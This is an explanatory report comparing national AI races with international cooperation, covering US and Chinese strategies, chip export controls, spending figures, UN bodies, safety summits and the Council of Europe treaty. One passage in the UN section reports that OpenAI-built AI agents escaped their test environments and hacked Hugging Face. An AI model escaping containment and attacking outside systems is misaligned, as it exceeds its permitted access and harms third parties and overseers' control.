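# International Cooperation and National Arms Races in AI Development

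## What are the two approaches, and how do they differ?

Governments both compete and cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI). They compete to have the best systems because they believe a lead brings wealth and military strength. They cooperate by setting up treaties, forums and warning channels to handle dangers that no country can contain within its own borders. The United States and China matter most to both efforts. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, the two together outspend the rest of the world on AI, and private companies largely decide what gets built. A government that wants to go faster therefore works mainly through companies, giving them money, permits, electricity and lighter rules.

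Much of the policy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training and running them takes computing power, or compute, which comes chiefly from specialised chips. Because these chips are physical goods that only a few companies make, governments can subsidise or withhold them far more easily than ideas or algorithms.

AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or harmful applications. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an intruder. Most major military technologies of the past came out of military programmes, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) points out that AI comes mainly from commercial firms with a worldwide supply chain. A government that restricts military uses of AI will usually affect civilian uses too.

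### The race approach

Under the race approach, a government's main aim is to keep its country ahead of rivals in AI, and it judges rules by whether they slow the country down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes this policy but gives a fair account of a strong version, in which the target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A racing government avoids rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own frontier developers and tries to slow its competitors' developers.

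Both priorities appear in the United States' *2025 AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The Trump administration told agencies to identify and repeal federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to limit AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. It also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, had opened under the previous administration. Other measures would speed up permits for data centres, expand the power grid and bring chip factories back to the country. The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, adds stricter enforcement of export controls, which are national restrictions on foreign parties buying or remotely using goods such as advanced chips.

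The administration still supported safety work. It asked for research into interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), better testing and secure data centres. It justified the interpretability research mainly by arguing that armed forces cannot easily rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Safety measures fit into a race approach when they help the country use AI, but come under suspicion when they hold developers back. By the same test, the plan still lets states pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

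Winning is harder to define. In the plan's introduction, which the think tank CNAS reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration reasons that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. It compares the effort to the space race. Donald Trump's preface, as Computer Weekly reported, sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But unlike a Moon landing, dominance is a position that a country has to keep defending. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, objects that AI development is continuous and has no definite endpoint, which makes it hard to declare a winner.

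### What the competition is about

Whether that objection holds depends on which competition one has in mind, because the phrase "AI race" runs three together.

Armed forces compete over military AI, which is software that lets tanks, aircraft and submarines detect targets and manoeuvre on their own, or that supports command centres and logistics. The advantage matters only relative to an opponent, and nobody can measure it accurately in advance. Meserole compares this to the 1930s, when every major power knew roughly what radar, mechanised artillery and aircraft could do, but none knew for certain how an enemy would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France.

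Competition for economic advantage concerns productivity, market share and whose technical standards other countries adopt. Both sides can gain at once, and a country that falls behind may catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this is not a race in their sense, because a race needs a clearly defined goal state and "there is no GDP race".

Another race is for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that superintelligence might quickly follow AGI because AI systems would help build better AI systems, which would then do the same. Some writers expect the first country to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other state. This race has something like a finish line, and countries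 that lose it might never catch up.

Sources disagree about whether any government is racing to build AGI or superintelligence. Chatham House calls it the key goal of the competition between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a more sceptical view, that the strong version of the race story comes almost entirely from the West and that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. In 2024, however, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But most of what the 2025 plan orders (power, factories, exports, wider use in business and the armed forces) makes sense as economic and military competition even if superintelligence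 never arrives.

The motives behind the two approaches are also hard to separate. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), governments publicly give economic and scientific reasons, while certain military and intelligence leaders privately ask how to get AGI first. The public reasons are easy to document, but the claim about private discussions is a plausible inference.

In September 2026, Trump announced that the US government would say "super intelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence", according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). A US government document about "SI" may therefore be about ordinary software.

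### Cooperative initiatives

A cooperative initiative is a treaty, forum, declaration, scientific body or communication channel through which states try to reduce shared AI risks or share the benefits of AI. Members' commitments vary greatly from one initiative to another.

Sharing the benefits of AI is the least demanding form of cooperation. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) that China and the United States should both help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Such help can also be a way of competing. The American plan offers hardware, models and standards to countries that join "America's AI alliance", on the grounds that they would otherwise turn to rivals. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Asia Times,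 2026).

Managing risks means everyone keeps building AI, but governments exchange warnings, agree on testing methods or keep a line open for emergencies. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the leading AI countries must share information on emerging safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The lightest version of this approach is a confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what a state may build.

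Limiting development demands far more of states, which would have to accept a ceiling on what their developers may build or agree to pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) proposes such a regime, which would include China and rely on safety standards, controls on compute, and verification that each party is complying. Verification is an obstacle to such proposals. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

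A government can support sharing the benefits of AI and refuse any limit on its development without contradicting itself. When a country says it "supports international cooperation on AI," readers therefore learn very little unless they know which kind of cooperation it means.

### The two compared

| | Race approach | Cooperative initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stay ahead of rivals | Reduce risks that countries share, or spread benefits |
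| Main instruments | Investment, faster permits, lighter domestic rules, military adoption, export controls | Treaties, declarations, forums, scientific bodies, communication channels |
| Treatment of rules | A cost when they slow domestic developers, a tool when they slow the rival | A way to make every party's conduct safer and easier to predict |
| View of the rival | A threat to outpace | A competitor whose accidents could hurt everyone, and so a necessary partner |
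| Idea of success | A lasting lead | Fewer accidents and misunderstandings, wider access, limits that hold |

The row on rules is easy to misread because export controls are also a strict form of regulation. A racing government loosens the rules on its own developers and tightens them on foreign ones, so whether racing "weakens regulation" depends on the regulation in question.

The table also makes the contrast look sharper than it is in practice. A race approach is an overall policy and a cooperative initiative is an instrument, so one government can have both. Meserole laid out the range for the United States and China in 2018. Full cooperation, at one end, meant open trade in commercial AI and joint bodies to monitor military uses. Meserole ruled it out because neither side trusted the other enough to depend on its technology. Full competition, at the other end, meant strict export controls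 on hardware and software, which would have split a global supply chain at a cost neither could afford. The middle option combined controls on selected goods with channels for sharing information about them. Meserole called this the "least worst option" and worried that governments would apply the controls ad hoc. Xiao, writing from Beijing seven years later, reaches a similar position, with "managed competition" alongside selective cooperation.

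The United States took both approaches within one week in September 2026. Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and three days later the White House announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two positions are compatible because such a channel doesn't limit anyone's AI development.

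China's position is mixed too. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But when leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures that same month, neither China nor the United States supported them, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). According to Chatham House, the European Union has shifted from safety towards "competitiveness", and the British government promised AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment.

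### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is one reason governments drift towards racing even when they would rather not. When one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds in kind, which can leave both with more weapons and less security. The American political scientist John Herz named the dilemma around 1950. It arises because no authority above states can guarantee their safety and no state can be sure of another's intentions. Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) explains that almost any defensive capability has some offensive use, so precautions look like threats.

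For example, Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, citing national security. Xiao writes that people in China see this as an effort to contain the country's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times conclude that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, Washington will eventually have a new reason to worry, because its controls will not be able to reach China's chip industry.

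AI probably makes the dilemma worse than usual. Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same model and reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

In its pure form, however, the security dilemma describes states that want only to be safe, which limits what it can explain. A government that announces global dominance as its goal wants more than safety, and its rivals can feel threatened without misunderstanding its intentions.

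### The claim about harm

Critics of racing often also argue that it hurts a country's own people. They say rivalry between states leads governments to weaken, delay or abandon rules on AI, and that weaker rules then lead to harm, including to people's rights and the security of their data.

The concern that racing undermines safety predates today's frontier models. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that the race for the best AI makes both technical precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely. Rendall and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation, in which competitors lower their standards because they expect others to do the same.

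Each link needs separate evidence. The first requires evidence that a rival was a reason for weakening a rule. Some of that evidence is public, since the American plan gives "global leadership" as a reason for cutting red tape. But governments have other reasons to regulate AI companies lightly. Chatham House attributes the European shift to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and a desire for growth. Trump also argued for growth at the UN, saying he would not "stifle" something he considered bigger than the industrial revolution. Companies may also cite China to oppose rules they would dislike anyway.

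Proving that weaker rules caused harm requires showing that the missing rules would have prevented it. Data breaches and rights abuses also happen under strict laws, and a hostile state's hackers can steal records regardless of what an AI law requires.

The chain can also start without a real race. The 2019 paper attributes the damage to the race "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". If that is correct, proof that China is not racing to superintelligence would do little to protect the rules as long as officials in Washington still believed it was.

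## How do states compete for AI advantage, and is it really an arms race?

A government that wants an advantage in AI can speed up its own developers with subsidies, quick permits, military contracts and visas for researchers, or slow down a rival's with export controls. The United States does both. China relies more on helping its own developers, because Washington can regulate the companies that make the most advanced chips, although Beijing also controls exports of minerals that chipmakers need. The European Union (EU) is mostly trying to catch up.

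### National strategies

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order does not mention China. It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and required agencies to review everything they had done under Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe AI and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

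In his opening statement to *America's AI Action Plan*, which followed in July, Trump argued that dominance was a matter of national security because global competitors were racing to exploit the technology. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, names China as the competitor. The law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. One of them is to offer American technology to allies, which has commercial as well as diplomatic benefits. A ministry or hospital that builds its services on American technology will find it expensive to switch to Chinese technology later.

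China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It set targets for China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan worked more as a signal of Beijing's priorities than as a budget, and ministries, provinces and companies spent their own money on those priorities.

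Beijing's more recent plans focus mainly on adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, across industry, science, consumer services and government. A country could meet those targets with models well behind the frontier.

Chips are the other priority. A state fund for the industry raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, in its third and largest round, and the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Beijing also tries to do without American chips in order to speed up self-reliance, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of technology controls.

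The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, from April 2025, is mainly about building capacity. The Commission wants at least 13 "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers, and up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It also promised to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, make more data available to developers, attract researchers and make the EU's AI law easier to follow. The Commission worries about lost growth and dependence on foreign suppliers, but it does not present the plan as a response to an enemy.

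### What the spending figures count

Money matters in this competition because it buys compute. OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single future training run could need $100 billion, according to Chatham House. But the headline figures measure very different things.

| Amount | Who and when | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| $98 billion | China, 2025 | Forecast of AI investment, with no split between state and private money |
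| $110 billion | United States, 2025 | Private AI investment only |
| $527 billion | Largest cloud companies worldwide, 2026 | Industry estimate of capital spending |
| Up to $740 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | The companies' later plans for capital spending of every kind |
| $13.4 billion | US Defense Department, fiscal year 2026 | Budget request for autonomous systems |
| €200 billion | EU, over several years | Public and private money that the Commission hopes to raise |

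The first three figures come from Chatham House. The fourth is the sum of the spending plans that Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), with Alphabet and Meta counted at the top of their ranges. The last two are the governments' own figures.

China does not nearly match the United States, despite the figures of $98 billion and $110 billion. The American figure leaves out government money and seems to leave out most of what the largest companies build for themselves. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. However, that total includes things like Amazon's warehouses, and many of the data centres are outside the United States.

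The table shows that most of the money comes from companies. The Pentagon's request for autonomous systems is less than 2 per cent of what four companies plan to spend in the same year. The request excludes secret programmes and AI inside other budgets, so the true military share is larger, but secret programmes could not close a gap that large. American companies are spending mainly because they expect customers.

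### Armed forces, data and researchers

Military procurement gives armed forces early access to new systems and gives developers a buyer who cares less about price. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These sums are small for such companies, so the contracts probably matter more for the working relationship than for the revenue. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the People's Liberation Army draws on the work of civilian companies and universities. Beijing publishes no figure for its military AI spending. Its programme is mostly hidden and the American one is only partly public, so outsiders have difficulty comparing them.

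The United States and China also try to keep data at home. Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted sales of Americans' bulk sensitive data, such as genomes, health records and precise locations, to China and five other countries. China requires security reviews before companies send large volumes of personal or "important" data abroad. Each government wants to keep the other from using its data for espionage and for training models.

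Researchers are harder to control because they can leave. In October 2025, China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates who have no job offer yet. A few weeks earlier, Trump had imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route by which American technology companies hire skilled foreigners. His administration evidently put immigration politics ahead of the AI race when it imposed the fee.

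### Chip export controls

Of these instruments, chip controls target a rival most directly. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and US law covers many of those made abroad with American technology, so Washington can limit how much compute Chinese developers have. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a steady if uneven expansion of the controls since October 2022.

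Each round of chip export controls left a gap. In November 2023 Washington extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices were, and officials had to repeat this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese developer could still rent chips elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, and train a model on them over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from such rentals and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

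*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out a rule on the rentals that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions later. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because US officials see a high risk that buyers there will divert them, though companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their activities. The bureau also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in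 third countries.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of those chips. That is far below what a frontier training run needs, and linked data centres count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large job among a few medium-sized sites.

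The bureau gave military reasons for the rule, arguing that models trained on rented chips could help China develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick what shoppers and social media users see, because it judged that they pose no comparable threat. It also promised to consider licences case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

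US policy has not moved in one direction, either. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, sellers must show that they export less than half as much computing power as they ship to American customers, and that no military user will get it. Governments in an arms race do not normally sell a rival the means to a decisive weapon for a share of the proceeds.

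Two theories of advantage lie behind the reversals, as Rhodium Group explains. One camp, which includes the AI company Anthropic, expects AI systems to help build their successors so quickly that a short lead could become permanent, and wants to deny China compute now. The other, which includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expects ordinary gradual progress and would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Both camps want the United States ahead, but only the first thinks of chips roughly as a general thinks of munitions. (Whether the controls have preserved the American lead is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

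### The case against calling it an arms race

An AI arms race, as defined here, is competition in which states speed up AI development mainly because they fear that a rival will gain a military or strategic lead. Because this definition depends on motive, a large budget or a new model does not by itself show that states are in an arms race.

Critics' first objection is that AI is the wrong kind of technology for an arms race. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) describe machine learning as a toolbox of statistical methods, with uses as different as recognising objects and composing symphonies, and share Scott's doubt that anyone could declare a winner. They expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to drones and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, complained the same year that people used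 "arms race" for both economic rivalry and autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre applied a stricter definition, the one political scientists usually use, in which rivals' military spending grows abnormally fast because of each other. He found that military AI was far too small a part of defence budgets to qualify, but thought that fear of falling behind could tempt armed forces to skimp on testing.

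The forecast in Pascal and Hwang's article has held up poorly, since today's models can find serious flaws in widely used software. Their point that AI is a toolbox with many uses holds up better, but it doesn't rule out an arms race. Aircraft carried mail and passengers in the 1930s, and air forces still raced. When a technology has many uses, an arms race can take place in some of them while ordinary business continues in the rest.

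A newer objection to the arms race framing is that the United States and China are pursuing different goals. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, a piece for Cambridge's Bennett School, observes that Washington measures leadership by compute, market value and benchmark scores, while Beijing looks at how deeply AI is integrated into public services and industry. Turbov adds that focusing on these two powers leaves out everyone else. An analysis of 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, NATO and the African Union found that they were converging on priorities such as accountability and data protection.

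The "AI Plus" targets support Turbov's view of China's emphasis. But it is only an emphasis, since the 2017 plan sets a goal of world leadership in innovation by 2030, and Chinese companies build frontier models too. States can also alarm each other even when they want different things. The documents record what governments are willing to sign, and a government can endorse accountability while ordering autonomous drones. Turbov himself notes that NATO acknowledges fierce competition and has set up a board to put ethical principles for AI into practice.

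In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) use economics to argue against the race comparison. In a race, they write, two parties compete for something that only one can have and that neither can shut the other out of. AI models differ on both counts. A company can refuse to serve a country, as OpenAI did with China, but one person's use of a model does not stop anyone else's, and anybody can run DeepSeek's open models at home. Babic and Wong prefer to compare AI to the stag hunt, a game in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag and hunters who go off alone catch only a rabbit each.

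This argument works for models but poorly for the rest of the competition. Two companies cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once, and a military lead belongs to one side by definition. The stag hunt is also less comforting than they suggest, because a hunter who suspects the others will leave does best to chase a rabbit, even though everyone would prefer the stag. Political scientists have long used this game to model the security dilemma. If AI competition is a stag hunt, mistrust can still turn it into an arms race.

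The critics' most serious worry is that the label helps to create the race it describes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race existed, and in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he found little evidence that China was sprinting towards superintelligence. The cycle of American chip controls and Chinese self-reliance described earlier would be an example of talk helping to create a race. This argument gives governments a good reason to watch their language. But a race created this way would still be real, so the argument does not settle whether one is now under way.

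### Do the rivals react to each other?

If fear of a rival drives the competition, moves on one side should prompt moves on the other, and some clearly have. China's 2017 plan presented AI as a new focus of international competition that other major powers were already pursuing. America had responded by 2019, when the presidential candidate Andrew Yang told a debate audience that the country might be losing "the AI arms race" to China, citing Chinese data and research spending as evidence, as Pascal and Hwang recount.

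The best-documented exchange concerns minerals. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for Biden's widening chip controls, according to The Straits Times. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three, and China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

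The rule on rented chips tested that truce a year later. A Foreign Ministry spokesman in Beijing called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing could have carried out the threat simply by letting the suspension of the minerals ban lapse on 27 November, but officials extended the suspension three days before that date. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the United States went further.

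Rhodium Group traces the American rule to events at home, so it is also doubtful that the rule was a reaction to anything China had just done. Trump's party had lost the midterm elections, and Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to an executive who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. (Huang has since returned, after Trump lobbied for him.) Congress was also pressing for controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House had already passed a bill to control remote access. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), even though the Commerce Department normally handles export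 controls. Fear of China explains why such a rule appealed to them, but its timing owes more to the scandal over Huang's ties.

Retaliation over minerals is a trade conflict and doesn't speed up anyone's AI development. China's drive to make its own chips is more relevant to the definition of an arms race. China set up its state chip fund in 2014, eight years before Washington's first broad controls, so the sequence is less clear than critics of the controls suggest. China already wanted independence, but the controls made that goal more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy foreign chips.

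### Which parts fit the definition

Military AI fits the term "arms race" best, because armed forces want it largely in case an opponent has it. It is much harder to tell how fast this race is moving, because China publishes no budget for military AI and the United States publishes only part of its own.

The contest over chips resembles an arms race in its motives. American officials restrict chips because they fear what China's armed forces and spies could do with them, and Beijing funds self-reliance partly because it fears being cut off. But an export control alone is an attempt to slow another country down, which is closer to a blockade than to an arms build-up. It becomes part of an arms race when the target responds by accelerating, as China has done with chips but so far has chosen not to do with minerals.

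US policy on frontier models partly fits the definition of an arms race. Trump's stated reason for wanting dominance closely matches it, but his government mostly clears obstacles for companies that would be building anyway. The companies' own investment, "AI Plus" and the European plan don't fit, because all three would make sense even if the United States and China were allies. A government's policy would fit if it began to pay for training runs that no company would fund for profit, on the grounds that a rival might get there first. The congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 was asking for roughly that.

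## What have international initiatives achieved?

Since 2023, governments working on civilian AI have set up a scientific panel, a worldwide forum, a series of summits and a network of testing institutes, and have negotiated one binding treaty. This work has given them shared evidence and definitions, and some written promises from companies. None of these initiatives limits how capable a model may be or how fast a country may develop one. The treaty protects human rights but exempts national security activities. The UN Security Council could impose limits on every country, but it has only heard testimony about frontier models.

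### The United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Its 39 experts could only make recommendations, but governments soon took up two of them, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue open to every state. The UN's 193 member states included both in the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement they adopted in September 2024, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* Neither deals with military AI.

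The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals. They review existing research, much as the UN's climate panel does, and their reports may not tell governments what to do. In a preliminary report in July 2026, they warned of harm to users' mental health, AI's "potential use as a destructive tool" and difficulty controlling it, according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

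Besides these general warnings, the panel has examined a specific incident. In September 2026 it explained in a brief how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The brief came only two months after the hack and gave governments without their own AI laboratories a technical account that did not come from the companies involved.

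The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum whose stated tasks are to discuss cooperation and share best practices and lessons. At its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 people took part. Two months later the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in which the protection of children was a recurring theme. The summary does not commit any government to anything.

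In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij explains that the forum's legitimacy comes from including every country on formally equal terms, but that this inclusiveness also tends to reduce any agreement to the lowest common denominator. The forum's second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will test this, because its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities.

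In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, sponsored by the United States, on safe and trustworthy AI. In July, it adopted one sponsored by China on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding.

### The summits and the safety institutes

Britain started a separate series of summits in November 2023 with a meeting at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed a scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now also co-chairs the UN panel.

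The most specific promises came from companies at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI developers, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to assess their models for severe risks, to publish the thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

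The consensus broke in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

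At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. It was easy to sign because it mostly described voluntary projects to spread the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI at the same event. The organisers had also changed the subject from safety, the focus of Britain's AI Safety Summit, to impact, and named the meeting the AI Impact Summit.

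The summits' most practical result may be the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. Ten members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The institutes share methods and run joint tests, but they cannot block a model's release.

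In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Rival governments will therefore need to settle on a testing method before they can use test results to judge compliance with any future agreement.

Politics has also affected the network. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the American one. The network itself has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. Both countries still belong to it, which suggests that technical work on testing can survive a change of government better than summit declarations can.

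### Rules written by richer democracies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. The principles are voluntary, but laws including the EU's AI Act have drawn on the OECD's definition of an AI system. France and Canada started the Global Partnership on AI around the same time, as a French delegate recalled in a United Nations Security Council debate. The partnership has since merged into the OECD's work.

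The G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies can now report through the OECD on how they follow the code, and 20 organisations did so in the first round, in 2025. The reports make companies' practices easier to compare, although the companies write them themselves.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, went further with a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024), 57 countries negotiated it. It opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, according to JURIST's *Council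 of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). The first signatories included Britain, the EU and the United States, then under Joe Biden.

Countries that ratify the convention must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, each state decides how to address the risks in the rest of the private sector. The convention also excludes national defence and most research and development, and it lets states exempt activities that protect national security, so a government could comply fully without slowing its part in an AI arms race.

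The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. But *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, concludes that the convention's value will depend on ratification beyond Europe. The EU made sure the text would not conflict with its AI Act, so the convention probably adds little for EU members that already have stricter rules. It would change more in a country with no AI law.

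### China's proposals

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It is one government's statement of principles, including that every country has an equal right to develop AI, that states should not form exclusive groups to hold others back, and that the UN should have a central role. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an accompanying organisation, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

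On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), the other signatories were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 12 Asian countries and 10 African ones. Neither the United States nor any EU member signed. Guterres attended and called the new body a "natural development" of Xi's initiative (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

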